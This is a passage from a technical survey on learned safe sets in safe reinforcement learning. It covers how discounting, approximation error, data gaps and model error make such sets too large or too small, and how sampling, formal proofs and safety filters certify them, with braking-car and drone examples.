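Discounting can only make the set too large. Substituting the undiscounted value V into the right-hand side of the equation gives (1 − γ)h + γV, which is at most V because h ≤ V. Repeating the update can only lower the result further, so the discounted solution never exceeds V. Every safe state is therefore still labeled safe, but so are some doomed states.

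The size of the bias depends on the scale of h. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a constraint function with one negative value h_min and one positive value h_max, a doomed state's discounted value is at least h_min + γᴴ(h_max − h_min), where H bounds the number of steps before it fails. For the values −1 and +1, this is the formula above with n = H. Every doomed state is guaranteed to be labeled correctly if γ exceeds (h_min/(h_min − h_max))^(1/H), which is 0.9986 for H = 500. Raising h_max from 1 to 9 increases the limit at γ = 0.99 from 69 steps to 230.

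The bias matters most in systems that fail slowly. The vertical drone from the reachability benchmark, with its thrust parameter at 9.7, accelerates downwards at 0.1 m/s² even at full thrust. From rest at a height of 1.5 m, it takes 5.5 s to hit the floor. With a time step of 0.05 s, the violation is 110 steps away and the discounted value is −0.34. The braking car fails much faster. Its constraint function is a distance, and at 10 m/s the discounted boundary lies at about 5.3 m instead of 5.5 m.

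If h has only two values, a lower threshold can remove the bias. Every safe state then has the value h_min, so any threshold between h_min and the lowest value of a doomed state separates the two groups. This fails when h is a distance, because a safe state can then have a higher value than a doomed one. A simulated car approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s from 5.4 m away will crash and has a discounted value of about −0.12, while a car standing still 0.05 m from the obstacle is safe and has a value of −0.05.

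Later papers agree that the sign of the discounted value does not give the exact safe set. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the solution recovers the true value as γ approaches 1. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same condition when reading a policy's safe set from the sign, and cites Fisac and colleagues for it. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the discounting "ad hoc".

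In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) prove that when a controller must reach a target as well as avoid violations, discounting can only shrink the set of successful states, "unlike the previously derived safety-only analog". The difference arises because an episode that ends early counts as a success in a pure safety problem if no violation has happened yet, but as a failure in a reach-avoid problem if the controller has not yet reached the target.

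*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) uses another form of discounting, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ. This keeps the sign exact because γᵗ is always positive. For an avoidance problem, the equation is V(x, π) = max{h(x), γV(x′, π)}, and its solution is the largest value of γᵗh(xₜ) along the trajectory. With γ = 0.99, a violation of size 1 that is 500 steps away contributes only 0.0066, while every safe state has a value of zero. A small network error can therefore reverse a state's safe or unsafe label. Wang and Zhang raise this objection to FVI, the method that nearly matched theirs on the Dubins car.

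Experiments do not always show the discount bias. In a task with four state variables, He and colleagues found similar boundaries with and without discounting. FISOR, the discounted method in the Dubins-car comparison, erred only by rejecting safe states, an error that exact discounting cannot produce. Discounting also has little effect in that task because the car cannot delay an unavoidable collision by more than about ten steps. More likely, FISOR rejected safe states because it replaces the minimum over actions with a weighted average over recorded actions, which raises the value and shrinks the learned safe set.

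If discounting causes the learned set to include unsafe states, those states will be the ones with the longest time to failure, and the set will shrink when the discount factor γ rises.

### Approximation error

Tan and colleagues calculate how accurately a network must fit a discounted value for its level set to be a valid barrier. Their CartPole reward is 1 per safe step, so a state that can stay safe forever has the optimal value 1/(1 − γ), and a state that must fail after k steps has the value (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). If every state that must fail does so within H steps, its value is at least γᴴ/(1 − γ) lower than that of a state that can stay safe.

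Suppose the learned value V̂ is within ε of the optimum at every state, with

ε < γᴴ / (2(1 − γ)).

A threshold R then fits inside the gap with a margin of ε on each side. The theorem shows that B = R − V̂ is a valid control barrier function, provided that its decay parameter satisfies

α ≥ 2ε / (1/(1 − γ) + ε − R).

Every safe state has a learned value of at least 1/(1 − γ) − ε, so it is on the safe side of R, and every doomed state is on the other side. From any safe state, some action leads to another safe state, and the learned value can fall by at most 2ε in that step. The condition on α allows for that drop.

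With γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. The tolerance is about 45 for H = 10, 18 for H = 100 and 0.33 for H = 500, so a system that takes hundreds of steps to fail needs a far more accurate network. Tan and colleagues call their bound "very permissive", but their only example uses H = 10, and they give the tolerance as 47 when the formula yields 45.

With the threshold R = 50 and α = 0.1 used in the CartPole experiments, the theorem also requires a worst error below about 2.6, which is stricter than the headline tolerance. Even with a perfect network, a state is labeled safe at R = 50 if it will fail in 69 steps or more, the same limit as for the discounted reachability value.

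The theorem requires an error bound at every state, but training minimises an average over sampled transitions, which can be small even when some errors are large. For example, if a network outputs 100 everywhere, the training target on a transition without a violation is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the error is zero. Only a transition into a violation has an error, which is 100, the largest the scale allows. If one in 10,000 sampled transitions leads into a violation, the mean squared error is 1, even though the network labels every doomed state safe.

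A network can also have small errors on every transition and still end up far from the correct value, because each target depends on the network's own estimate of the next state. A consistent error of 0.1 per step can accumulate to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.99. Lee and colleagues cite a worst-case bound that also covers the policy. If every update is wrong by at most e at each state, and the policy always picks the best action according to the current values, the policy's value can end up as far as

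2γe / (1 − γ)²

from the optimum. For γ = 0.99 this is 19,800e, and for γ = 0.999 it is about two million times e. These are limits on what can go wrong and not typical errors, but they explain why raising γ is not a free remedy for discounting. Moving the 69-step limit to 693 steps makes this error bound about a hundred times looser.

This helps to explain why training error was a poor guide to validity in Tan and colleagues' CartPole test.

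Approximation error can make L too large in some places and too small in others. In tests, it typically appears as misclassified states on both sides of the boundary, and their locations change when training is repeated with a different random seed.

### Missing data

Whether a coverage error makes L too large or too small depends on what the data lack. If they contain no violations, L becomes too large. Xue and colleagues describe robot data in which an operator stops each run just before a collision. The last recorded states obey the constraint, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. Because h = −1 at every recorded state, a value of −1 everywhere fits the data perfectly, and the data provide no basis for labeling any state unsafe.

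Online training can have the same gap. Tan and colleagues end an episode at the first violation, so training misses most unsafe states beyond a thin layer at the edge of the unsafe region. They added training on sampled violations to fill this gap. They also started episodes from a wider range of states, which enlarged the learned safe set.

If the data lack good actions, the learned set L becomes too small. This happens in Monotone Viability Learning when the recorded drivers never brake hard. Wang and Zhang's further tests suggest that the kind of data matters more than the amount. On three tasks, training the safety networks on a quarter of the data gave about the same reward and cost as training on all of it.

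Requiring more evidence does not always make the policy safer either. In a task where a drone flies in circles, raising the retention threshold p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 lowered both cost and reward. At 0.3, reward fell further, but cost rose again. Wang and Zhang conclude that a strict threshold may exclude useful safe states without improving safety.

### Starting conditions of unknown feasibility

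A learner that chooses its own starting conditions also does not know which ones any policy could handle safely. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a car whose maximum deceleration depends on the weather. Ordinary training maximises average performance, so a condition that makes up 0.1% of episodes has little influence on the policy. If icy roads are that rare, the car may crash on all of them, including those where careful braking would have prevented a crash.

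Training against the worst condition helps only if every condition is survivable. If the training conditions include an icy road and a speed at which no controller can stop, every policy has the same worst result. An adversary that keeps choosing this case gives the policy nothing to learn from, so the policy does not improve on survivable roads.

The unsafe labels are also unreliable. A safe run proves that its starting condition is survivable, but a crash does not prove that its starting condition is unsurvivable, because another policy might have avoided it. A classifier trained on the current policy's successes and failures would therefore learn that policy's safe set rather than the true safe set S.

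The paper's method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, keeps a record of every condition that any earlier policy survived, and mixes these reliable examples with results from the current policy. Let D be the density of recorded successes at a condition, ρ the density of current tests, p the current policy's probability of staying safe, and w the weight on the record. The classifier's ideal output is

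(wD + (1 − w)pρ) / (wD + (1 − w)ρ).

At a condition that no policy can survive, D and p are both zero, so the output is zero. At a condition that an earlier policy survived but the current one always fails, the output is w if the two densities are equal, so with w = 0.9 the classifier still labels the condition survivable. The output is also zero at a survivable condition that no policy has yet survived. With ideal training, any remaining error therefore makes the estimated set too small.

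To reduce this error, the method trains more often on conditions it has not yet solved and on those it has started to fail again. In simulated robot tasks, its policies covered over 50% more hard starting conditions than the best existing method's policies did. At least a third of the conditions they covered were therefore survivable even though the other method failed on them, and judging S from those failures would have excluded them.

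### Undertrained values and policies

A value network may be wrong simply because it has not trained long enough. With one-step targets, information about a violation moves back only one time step per update. Chen and colleagues studied this on a simulated humanoid robot with a fixed walking policy. After 2,000 training steps with the discounted one-step update, the network labelled 49% of the states from which the robot later failed as safe on flat ground. The share was about 60% both on rough ground and with moving obstacles.

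Their own method uses the largest h over a random number of future steps, where λ is the probability of looking one step further. When the look-ahead ends, the learner uses its own estimate of the remaining future with a probability that falls by a factor δ for every step. With λ = 0.99, which gives an average look-ahead of 100 steps, the false-safe shares fell to 0.2%, 6.5% and 6.1%.

Chen and colleagues describe the version with λ = 0 as undiscounted, but with their default δ = 0.99, its average target is identical to the discounted target with γ = 0.99. This version did about as badly as the original, but that doesn't show that discounting caused almost none of the original error.

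The result for λ = 0.5 is better evidence. In the example where h jumps from −1 to +1, the exact solution for λ = 0.5 labels a state safe if the violation is at least 70 steps away, compared with 69 for λ = 0. Yet the false-safe share on flat ground was 32% for λ = 0.5 and 47% for λ = 0. Since the equation barely changed, the improvement must have come from faster learning.

This error makes L too large if the network starts with low values, because distant violations have not yet raised them, and too small if it starts with high values.

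An undertrained policy has a more predictable effect. A method that correctly evaluates the current policy learns S(π), so L is smaller than S. In work by He and colleagues, the set learned from an expert controller was smaller than the set learned from reinforcement learning, because the expert could not keep the system safe everywhere in S. Searching for better actions at the rejected states can reveal this error.

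When the policy and the value network train together, the network's values can also reflect an earlier policy. Suppose the car's policy first brakes at 10 m/s² and then shifts to 5 m/s² to earn more reward. Until the network adjusts, it labels a fifth of S as safe even though the new policy crashes from those states. Rao and colleagues note that a tiny change in the learned values can switch the policy to a completely different action, so the correct safety value can jump between updates. They therefore train the safety value faster than the value that determines the policy.

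### Wrong dynamics

An error in the dynamics model shifts the learned boundary outward or inward, depending on the direction of the error. If the model assumes the brakes decelerate the car at 10 m/s² and they really deliver 9, the car needs 5.6 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 5 m, and 1.9% of the box is wrongly labeled safe. If the model underestimates the brakes by the same amount, L leaves out 2.2% of S. Shih, Meier and Rai, in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, warn that for this reason a set computed in advance from assumed dynamics can become dangerous in use.

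Small errors in a learned model accumulate over a simulated trajectory. Xue and colleagues bound the effect for doomed states. Let δ now be the largest error in the model's one-step transition probabilities, and suppose a violation is certain after t steps. For h values of −1 and +1, their lower bound on the learned value becomes

2γᵗ(1 − tδ) − 1.

The factor γᵗ comes from discounting and the factor 1 − tδ from the model. With γ = 0.99, the bound stays positive for a violation 10 steps away if δ is below 4.5%, and for one 50 steps away if δ is below 0.35%. Above these limits, the theorem no longer rules out a false safe label. A model can therefore predict single steps well and still miss distant violations.

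Comparing predicted and actual trajectories from the same starting states is a test for model error. A model error usually produces a consistent difference, such as a car always stopping later than predicted, whereas fitting errors are more scattered.

### Random disturbances

With random disturbances, whether a state counts as safe can depend on how much risk the designer accepts. Suppose the car's brakes deliver 10 m/s² in 99% of episodes and 5 m/s² in the rest. The safe set covers 66.7% of the box if safety must be certain, and 83.3% if a 1% risk is acceptable. A learned set can therefore be correct for one requirement and too large for another.

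Training with the usual squared-error loss can result in a risk level that nobody intended, because the network learns the average of its targets. Suppose a state leads to a violation with probability p, and the worst future value of h is +1 if the violation occurs and −1 otherwise. Without discounting, the average is 2p − 1, so the network labels the state safe whenever p is at most one half.

Measuring the constraint as a distance can make this much worse. Suppose a car has a 3% chance of clearing an obstacle by 5 m and a 97% chance of clipping it by 0.1 m. If clearance counts as negative, the average is −0.053, so the state is labeled safe although a collision is almost certain. Learning the probability of a violation directly, as Ganai and colleagues do, avoids this problem because the size of the margin no longer matters.

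Other methods are designed for the worst disturbance instead of the average one. Rao and colleagues define the true safe set as the states that a policy can keep safe against any disturbance in a given set, even one that reacts to the controller's action. This safe set is smaller than one that tolerates some risk, and it can be needlessly small if the worst case almost never happens. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* notes that such methods need an additional model or a policy that generates disturbances. If the disturbance policy is poorly trained, it will miss the worst disturbances and the learned set L will be too large.

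Repeating an episode from the same start helps identify this problem. If some runs are safe and others are not, a single run is not enough to label that start reliably.

### Partial observation

A safety function that receives sensor readings must give the same label to all states that produce the same reading. A single lidar scan, for example, measures the distance to an obstacle but not the speed of approach. At 4 m, the braking car is safe below 8.9 m/s but can't avoid a collision above that speed.

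Suppose a network's only input is the distance, and it trains on states spread evenly over the box. It makes the fewest mistakes by labeling a state safe when most speeds at that distance are safe, which is true at 1.25 m or more. This rule labels half of all doomed states safe and 5% of safe states unsafe. To avoid labeling any doomed state safe, the network would have to require at least 5 m, and it would then label only 60% of S safe. A larger network or more data would not reduce these errors, but adding a speed measurement or a few past scans to the input would.

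Noise and unfamiliar readings add further errors. Chen and colleagues trained their safety functions in simulation and applied them to recordings from a real humanoid robot. The table gives the share of states preceding a failure that were labelled safe. The supervised network learned directly from the worst future h in each recorded simulation.

| Task | Method | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
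| Balance on flat ground | λ-Reachability | 0.2% | 20.3% |
| Balance on flat ground | Supervised | 0.1% | 19.9% |
| Avoiding a moving ball | λ-Reachability | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| Avoiding a moving ball | Supervised | 2.1% | 23.2% |

The supervised network uses neither discounting nor its own estimates as targets, but its false-safe share rose almost as much. Most of the increase must therefore come from the move to the real robot. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy body sensors contributed in the balance task, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of sensor noise from that of differences in the dynamics.

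### From symptom to likely cause

The same symptom can have several causes, so the last column gives a change or measurement that helps to tell them apart.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Direction of the error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed states get safe labels mainly when failure is far away | Discounting | Too large | Raise γ and train to convergence |
| The same, but γ has little effect | Slow learning from one-step targets | Too large if values start low | Train longer or use targets that look further ahead |
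| Scattered errors that change with the random seed | Approximation error | Either | Measure errors near the boundary, not the average loss |
| Almost every state gets a safe label | No violations in the data | Too large | Count recorded violations and runs stopped early |
| Safe states are missing, and more of the same data does not help | No good actions in the data | Too small | Add data from a more capable controller |
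| The policy fails mostly from rare starts | Survivable starts neglected in training | Too small | Train more often from those starts |
| L matches the policy's test runs, but other actions save rejected states | Undertrained policy | Too small | Search for safe trajectories outside L |
| The real system consistently stops later or earlier than predicted | Wrong dynamics model | Either | Compare predicted and actual trajectories |
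| Repeated runs from one start have different outcomes | Random disturbances | Too large if the network learns an average | Estimate the violation probability at each start |
| States with the same sensor reading have different outcomes | Partial observation | Either | Add speed or past readings to the input |

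## Correcting and certifying a learned safe set

Better training reduces the errors in a learned safe set L, but it never shows that none are left. Tests on random states can justify a stricter threshold, and a proof can cover every state. A controller can also check each action while the system is running. These guarantees rest on different assumptions about the dynamics, and "certified" can mean either that failures are rare or that they are impossible.

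### Tightening the threshold until sampled states pass

Suppose a network labels a state safe when its learned value V̂ is at most zero. Requiring V̂ ≤ −δ for some margin δ > 0 shrinks the set, starting with the states nearest the learned boundary. Tests can show when δ is large enough:

1. Choose a margin δ.
2. Draw N states independently and at random from those with V̂ ≤ −δ.
3. Run the learned controller from each of them.
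4. If any run violates the constraint, raise δ and test again with new states.

N follows from the earlier bound for tests without violations. If more than a share ε of the tightened set leads to a violation, the chance of a lucky pass is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. To keep it at or below β, we need

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, or N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

Feng and colleagues use ε = 10⁻³ and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing ln β = −36.84 by ln(1 − ε) = −0.0010005 gives N = 36,823 runs without a failure. N depends mostly on ε. Relaxing β to 1% would still take 4,603 runs, while lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ would take about 36.8 million. N does not depend on the number of state variables, which makes the approach attractive for large systems.

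The formula covers one test at a fixed margin. Step 4 gives the tester several chances of a lucky pass, but β is so small that the chance of a wrong certificate is still at most 10⁻¹⁴ after a hundred tests. A tester can also decide in advance to tolerate one failure, which raises N to about 40,550.

More refined versions choose δ directly from the sample. Scenario optimisation treats each sampled state as a constraint on δ and bounds the share of unsampled states for which the chosen δ would fail. Conformal prediction ranks the errors in the sample and sets δ so that a new error will rarely exceed it. Feng and colleagues use conformal prediction, following a 2024 method by Albert Lin and Somil Bansal. The resulting guarantee is again that, with confidence of at least 1 − β, at most a share ε of the tightened set is unsafe.

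### How much of the set survives

Feng and colleagues call the size of the tightened set the "recovered volume". The table compares their method, MPC-DeepReach, with plain DeepReach and with a network trained only on values from sampled plans. The figures are shares of the whole test region for the first three systems and shares of the true set for the last.

| System | State variables | DeepReach | Planned values only | MPC-DeepReach |
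|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3, including the thrust parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.62% |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.08% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.26% | 42.99% | 93.69% |
| Publisher-subscriber | 40 | 38.21% | not tested | 97.14% |

The drone's true safe set fills 26.22% of the region, and MPC-DeepReach's corrected set covers about 94% of it. For the quadrotor, the obstacle alone takes up 3.09% of the region, so the true safe set can fill at most 96.91%, and the corrected set covers at least 96% of the true safe set. The racing car's true safe set is unknown, so its corrected set, which fills 76.08% of the region, could cover nearly all of the true safe set or far less.

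As the zeros show, a single margin can remove the entire set, because the same δ applies everywhere and serious errors in one region shrink the set in all the others. On the drone, the network trained on planned values also lost its entire set, even though its mean squared error was 0.41, against 7.81 for plain DeepReach. On the racing car, MPC-DeepReach recovered nothing when its training plans began from 150,000 states, 53.4% with 210,000 and 76.3% with 300,000. More data brought no further gain.

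The runs lasted 1.2 s for the drone and 1 s for the other systems, so "safe" here means safe for about a second. In a longer test, Feng and colleagues used the racing car's value function to filter an unsafe driving policy. The filtered car never left the track in 30 runs of 25 s each, all starting inside the corrected set, whereas the unfiltered policy crashed every time. If the starts were random, the 95% upper bound on the filtered policy's failure rate is 9.5%.

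### An average over the sampling distribution

The 0.1% limit applies to the share of states in the tightened set from which the controller fails, and that share depends on how the tester drew the sample. The limit does not apply to each state's failure probability, because in a deterministic system the controller either fails from a given state every time or never does.

The braking car shows how misleading the average can be. With a margin of 0.71 m added to the learned rule d ≥ 0.4v, 0.099% of the accepted states are doomed in continuous time, which meets the 0.1% target. But all of these states have speeds above about 9.5 m/s. At 10 m/s, the new rule accepts distances as short as 4.71 m, while the car needs 5 m to stop. If the car always arrives at 10 m/s, from a distance drawn uniformly from the accepted range, it crashes in 5.5% of cases, 55 times the certified rate.

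Using the set in a safety filter can cause the same problem. A permissive filter intervenes only near the boundary, so a policy that gains reward by approaching the boundary spends much of its time where the false-safe states are. A certificate for uniformly drawn initial states does not cover the distribution of states that this policy visits.

### Proofs for networks and polynomials

A formal proof covers every state in the set, including those that sampling would miss. A network with ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, divides the state space into regions and is affine on each, meaning its slope is constant there. An exact verifier can therefore check the barrier condition region by region.

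A hand-made example for the car shows what such a check can catch. The example replaces the braking distance v²/20 with straight lines between its values at 0, 5 and 10 m/s. The lines lie on or above the parabola, so the resulting function accepts only states from which the car can stop. It still fails as a barrier function, because a car on the boundary at 5 m/s leaves the set even under full braking, although it will stop in time. The required distance falls by 0.25 m for each 1 m/s of speed lost, so full braking lowers it by 2.5 m per second, while the car approaches the obstacle at 5 m per second.

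Steeper lines, with slopes of 0.5 below 5 m/s and 1 above it, make the function a valid barrier in continuous time, and it then covers 82.5% of the true safe set S. With ten pieces of equal width, each with a slope that matches its highest speed, it covers 96.9%. Using more pieces loses less of the set but gives the verifier more regions to check.

The number of regions is the main obstacle for real networks. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) note that deciding whether a network breaks an input-output rule is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They instead estimate statistically where a navigation policy chooses unsafe actions, remove those regions and build a barrier function around the rest. Their robots had no violations at deployment. However, they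 argue that the remaining set suits a barrier function because it is compact (closed and bounded), and compactness does not show that there is an action that keeps the robot inside.

Sum-of-squares methods use polynomials instead of neural networks. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares, such as v² − 10v + 25 = (v − 5)², can't be negative. A solver can search for such a form efficiently, so the designer writes the barrier condition as a requirement that a polynomial is never negative and lets the solver look for a proof. If the dynamics aren't polynomial, the designer has to approximate them with polynomials.

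Huang, Li and Han (2022), in *Barrier Certified Safety Learning Control*, combined this with reinforcement learning on a pendulum with two state variables, whose angle had to stay within 1 radian of upright. They replaced the sine in its dynamics with a polynomial and used a Gaussian process to estimate the approximation error and the unknown part of the dynamics, so the proof holds only with a certain probability. Their lower bound on that probability is (1 − δ)ᵏ for k measurements, where δ is now the allowed error probability for each measurement. With δ = 1% and k = 100, the bound is about 37%.

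Their condition is also stricter than the usual barrier inequality, because it does not let B rise at all inside the set. For the car with B = −d + v²/20, anything less than full braking raises B, so the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved, even with the obstacle far away.

### Piecewise-affine barriers from data

*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) makes the safety proof part of training. The paper contrasts this with SEEV, a 2024 method that performs exact verification of ReLU barrier functions after training. The 2025 method needs no model, only recorded transitions and a Lipschitz constant ℓ that bounds how far apart next states can be. If two state-action pairs are a distance c apart, their next states are at most ℓc apart.

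The recorded states become the corners of triangles that cover the constraint set, or of the corresponding shapes in higher dimensions. The barrier function W is affine on each triangle, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. At every corner x of triangle i, the learner requires

W(x′) − γᵢW(x) + bℓcᵢ < 0.

Here b is the largest slope of W, cᵢ is the largest distance between the triangle's corners, with their actions included in the distance, and γᵢ ≥ 0 is a number the learner chooses for each triangle. Between the corners, the next state can differ from the interpolated one by at most ℓcᵢ, which changes W by at most bℓcᵢ. The last term covers that change, so the condition holds throughout the triangle. If W(x) ≤ 0, then W(x′) ≤ 0, and the system stays in the set. Where W is positive, a large γᵢ makes the condition easy to meet, so unsafe states do not restrict the solution.

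This is a proof for every state in the set, provided ℓ is an upper bound and the transitions are deterministic. If the designer estimates ℓ from data, the proof is only as reliable as that estimate.

The error term shrinks the set that the method can certify. On the boundary, W(x) = 0, so the next state must land at least ℓcᵢ inside. In one of the examples, with ℓ = 4.05 and a grid spacing of 0.02, this margin is about 0.11 in a square 2 units wide. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find only sets whose boundary states move strictly inwards. The car's true safe set, S, does not meet this condition, because a fully braking car that starts on the curve d = v²/20 stays on it until it stops. The method could therefore approach S but never reach it.

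All the tested systems have two state variables. For a linear system with one control, Strong and colleagues used 441 states with 21 actions each. Their plot shows the resulting set approaching the largest control invariant set, but they give no percentage. For a nonlinear system without a control, they needed 10,201 transitions, and the learned set was larger than one from a standard model-based method. The method also depends on triangulation, and they note that the usual kind becomes difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent algorithms handle up to 17.

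### Learning with a margin for error

A short proof explains the margins that He and colleagues add to their state-action barriers to absorb learning error. In the version that learns from an expert controller, the learner fits two functions: Q_B(x, u), which judges actions, and q(x), which defines the protected set. Let ε now be a bound on the learning error, and β the factor that limits q along the expert's path. The proof needs two inequalities:

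- For the expert's action, Q_B ≤ βq(x) + ε.
- For every action, q(x′) ≤ Q_B(x, u) + ε.

Suppose q(x) ≤ 2ε/(1 − β). The expert's action then has Q_B ≤ 2βε/(1 − β) + ε = (1 + β)ε/(1 − β). If the controller accepts every action with Q_B up to that bound, it always has at least one action available. Any action it accepts leads to q(x′) ≤ (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) + ε = 2ε/(1 − β), so the next state is in the same set. The designer trains against a constraint stricter by 2ε/(1 − β) so that this enlarged set still satisfies the original constraint.

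In a narrow space, the margin can remove nearly all of the set. If a robot must stay within 1 m of the centre of a corridor, the 1 m margin from the earlier example with ε = 5 cm and β = 0.9 leaves only the centre line. A designer who already has a barrier function and learns only its state-action form needs a smaller margin of 2βε/(1 − β), which is 90 cm in this case.

These formulas turn a bound on the learning error into a guarantee, but they don't supply the bound. Both inequalities must hold at every state in the set, and the second must also hold for every action. He et al. leave this check to existing exact or probabilistic verification tools. If the designer estimates ε from samples, the final guarantee is statistical too.

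### Certifying a small set and extending it by simulation

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids verifying a learned set at all. Its method, PS2-RL, starts from a small base set around an equilibrium, where a linear controller provably keeps the system safe. A learned backup policy then tries to bring the system into the base set from elsewhere. At each decision, the controller simulates the backup policy for a time T and computes

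B(x) = max{ max over t ≤ T of h(xₜ), B₀(x_T) },

where xₜ is the simulated state after time t and B₀ is at most zero exactly on the base set. If B(x) ≤ 0, the backup plan obeys the constraint and ends in the base set. Following that plan for a moment leaves the rest of it intact, and the linear controller can extend it inside the base set. The states with B ≤ 0 therefore form a control invariant set, however badly the backup network learned its task. A poor backup policy only makes the set smaller.

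So and colleagues also built a barrier from the future behavior of a single policy, but they trained a network to predict that behavior and still had to verify the network. PS2-RL simulates the behavior instead, which removes the prediction error but requires an accurate model of the dynamics.

For the car, the states where it is stopped short of the obstacle can serve as the base set, and full braking can serve as the backup. The car needs up to 1 s to stop, so with T = 1 s the method covers all of S. With T = 0.5 s, it covers only the states in S with speeds up to 5 m/s, which make up 57.5% of S.

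The backup policy learns to maximize a score that is γᴺ if it safely reaches the base set from a given state after N steps, and zero otherwise. A second policy then learns the actual task. A final layer replaces each action the second policy proposes with the nearest one that satisfies the barrier inequality along the simulated backup trajectory. The backup policy's action always satisfies this inequality, so the layer can find a solution within the actuator limits.

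The method had no violations in 10,000 test episodes on either of two tasks. In the first, a vehicle with three state variables followed a path that partly left its lane. Using a learned backup policy instead of a hand-designed one reduced the typical sideways tracking error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. A baseline with a sum-of-squares barrier was equally safe, but its error was 1.75 m. In a separate test with a longer T, the learned set covered 98.18% of the largest control invariant set on one slice, at 5 m/s.

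The second task was a quadrotor with ten state variables flying a vertical loop whose top was above a 3 m ceiling. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, and the typical position error fell from 1.34 m to 0.59 m. Adding two walls raised the number of inequalities from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 ms.

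The guarantee covers states from which the backup plan works, provided the system is deterministic and the designer has its equations or a differentiable simulator of it. It does not cover model error. The work includes no hardware tests and leaves uncertain dynamics and perception-based constraints to future research.

### When a safety filter costs no performance

PS2-RL trains its task policy with the safety layer in place, which raises the question of whether training under a filter makes the final policy worse. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that it need not. Their theorem concerns a perfect filter, which has two properties at every state in S:

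- If the proposed action keeps the next state in S with certainty, the filter leaves it alone.
- Otherwise, the filter replaces it with an action that does.

The policy is then trained in a modified environment where the filter is part of the dynamics. If every episode starts in S, the system never leaves S, even while the policy is exploring. A policy whose return is within ε of the best in this environment is also within ε of the best safe policy in the original problem, as long as the same filter stays on.

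The filter never changes a safe action, so every safe policy earns the same return with the filter as without it. Conversely, every filtered policy acts safely. The two problems therefore have the same achievable returns, and so the same best return.

This argument fails for a filter that protects a smaller set K, because the filter overrides some safe actions. Suppose a car 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s must reach it as soon as possible and stop there. Under a perfect filter, the car coasts for 5 m and then brakes fully, which takes 1.5 s in total. If the filter protects only d ≥ v²/10, the car is already on the boundary and has to brake at 5 m/s² all the way, which takes 2 s. More training can't remove this half-second delay. The policy can still become the best among those that stay in K, and *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves a matching result for its own method.

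A filter can be too restrictive even when its barrier function's level set is exactly S. With a small α, the filter overrides safe actions deep inside S, so it is not perfect in Oh and colleagues' sense.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, with five training runs per task. One checked a learned value function and had some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered baselines. The other simulated a learned fallback policy and allowed an action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. It had no violations during training. Returns with both filters were at least as high as with standard training, and on a circling task the simulation-based filter did clearly better.

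These results are consistent with the theorem but do not test its main condition, because Oh and colleagues did not measure how much of S either filter protected. The higher return on the circling task probably came from better exploration, since the filter kept the car from wasting time on unsafe driving. The theorem concerns only the return after training has converged.

The filter also has to stay on after training. Without its safety layer, the trained PS2-RL quadrotor policy had no safe episodes. Adding the layer only after training made every episode safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse.

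### Choosing a route for 2, 13 and 40 state variables

For a system with two state variables and a known model, such as the braking car, there is little reason to learn the set. A grid of 10,000 points gives an almost exact S, and a small margin covers the interpolation error. A filter built on that grid is close to perfect, so a policy trained under it should lose almost no performance. A designer who wants a proof can use a sum-of-squares method, because the car's dynamics and its exact barrier function −d + v²/20 are both polynomial. If only recorded transitions and a reliable Lipschitz constant are available, the piecewise-affine method is the better choice, although it leaves a strip along the boundary uncertified.

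A grid over the quadrotor's 13 variables would be too large to compute, and the choice of method depends mainly on the model. If the model is accurate and the quadrotor can hover safely somewhere, simulating a backup policy protects the quadrotor at each state it visits. The largest system in the PS2-RL tests had ten variables, but the computation needed for its main calculation grows with the cube of that number, so 13 variables would require only about 2.2 times as much.

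If the simulator is a black box, statistical correction is the practical option. It need not remove much of the set, since Feng and colleagues recovered 93.69% of it. They train in several stages, but Park and Tu report that a simpler method often matches their safety results. The same correction works for either method because it needs only a learned value and a controller to run.

With 40 variables, the designer should first look for structure. For example, the exact formula for the publisher-subscriber system is better than any learned set. Simulating a fallback policy is still an option for a robot that can always stop safely. The car in Oh and colleagues' tests had more than 40 observed variables. This method does not suit the publisher-subscriber task, where the goal is to reach a target and there is no base set to stay in.

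Without such structure, statistical correction still takes only 36,823 successful runs, the same as for two variables. But uniform samples of the publisher-subscriber system almost never include states near the target, so a 99.9% certificate could hold even if the labels throughout that region were wrong. The tester should therefore repeat the certification on a second sample, drawn from the states the controller visits in use. Each run should contribute only one randomly chosen state, to keep the sampled states independent.
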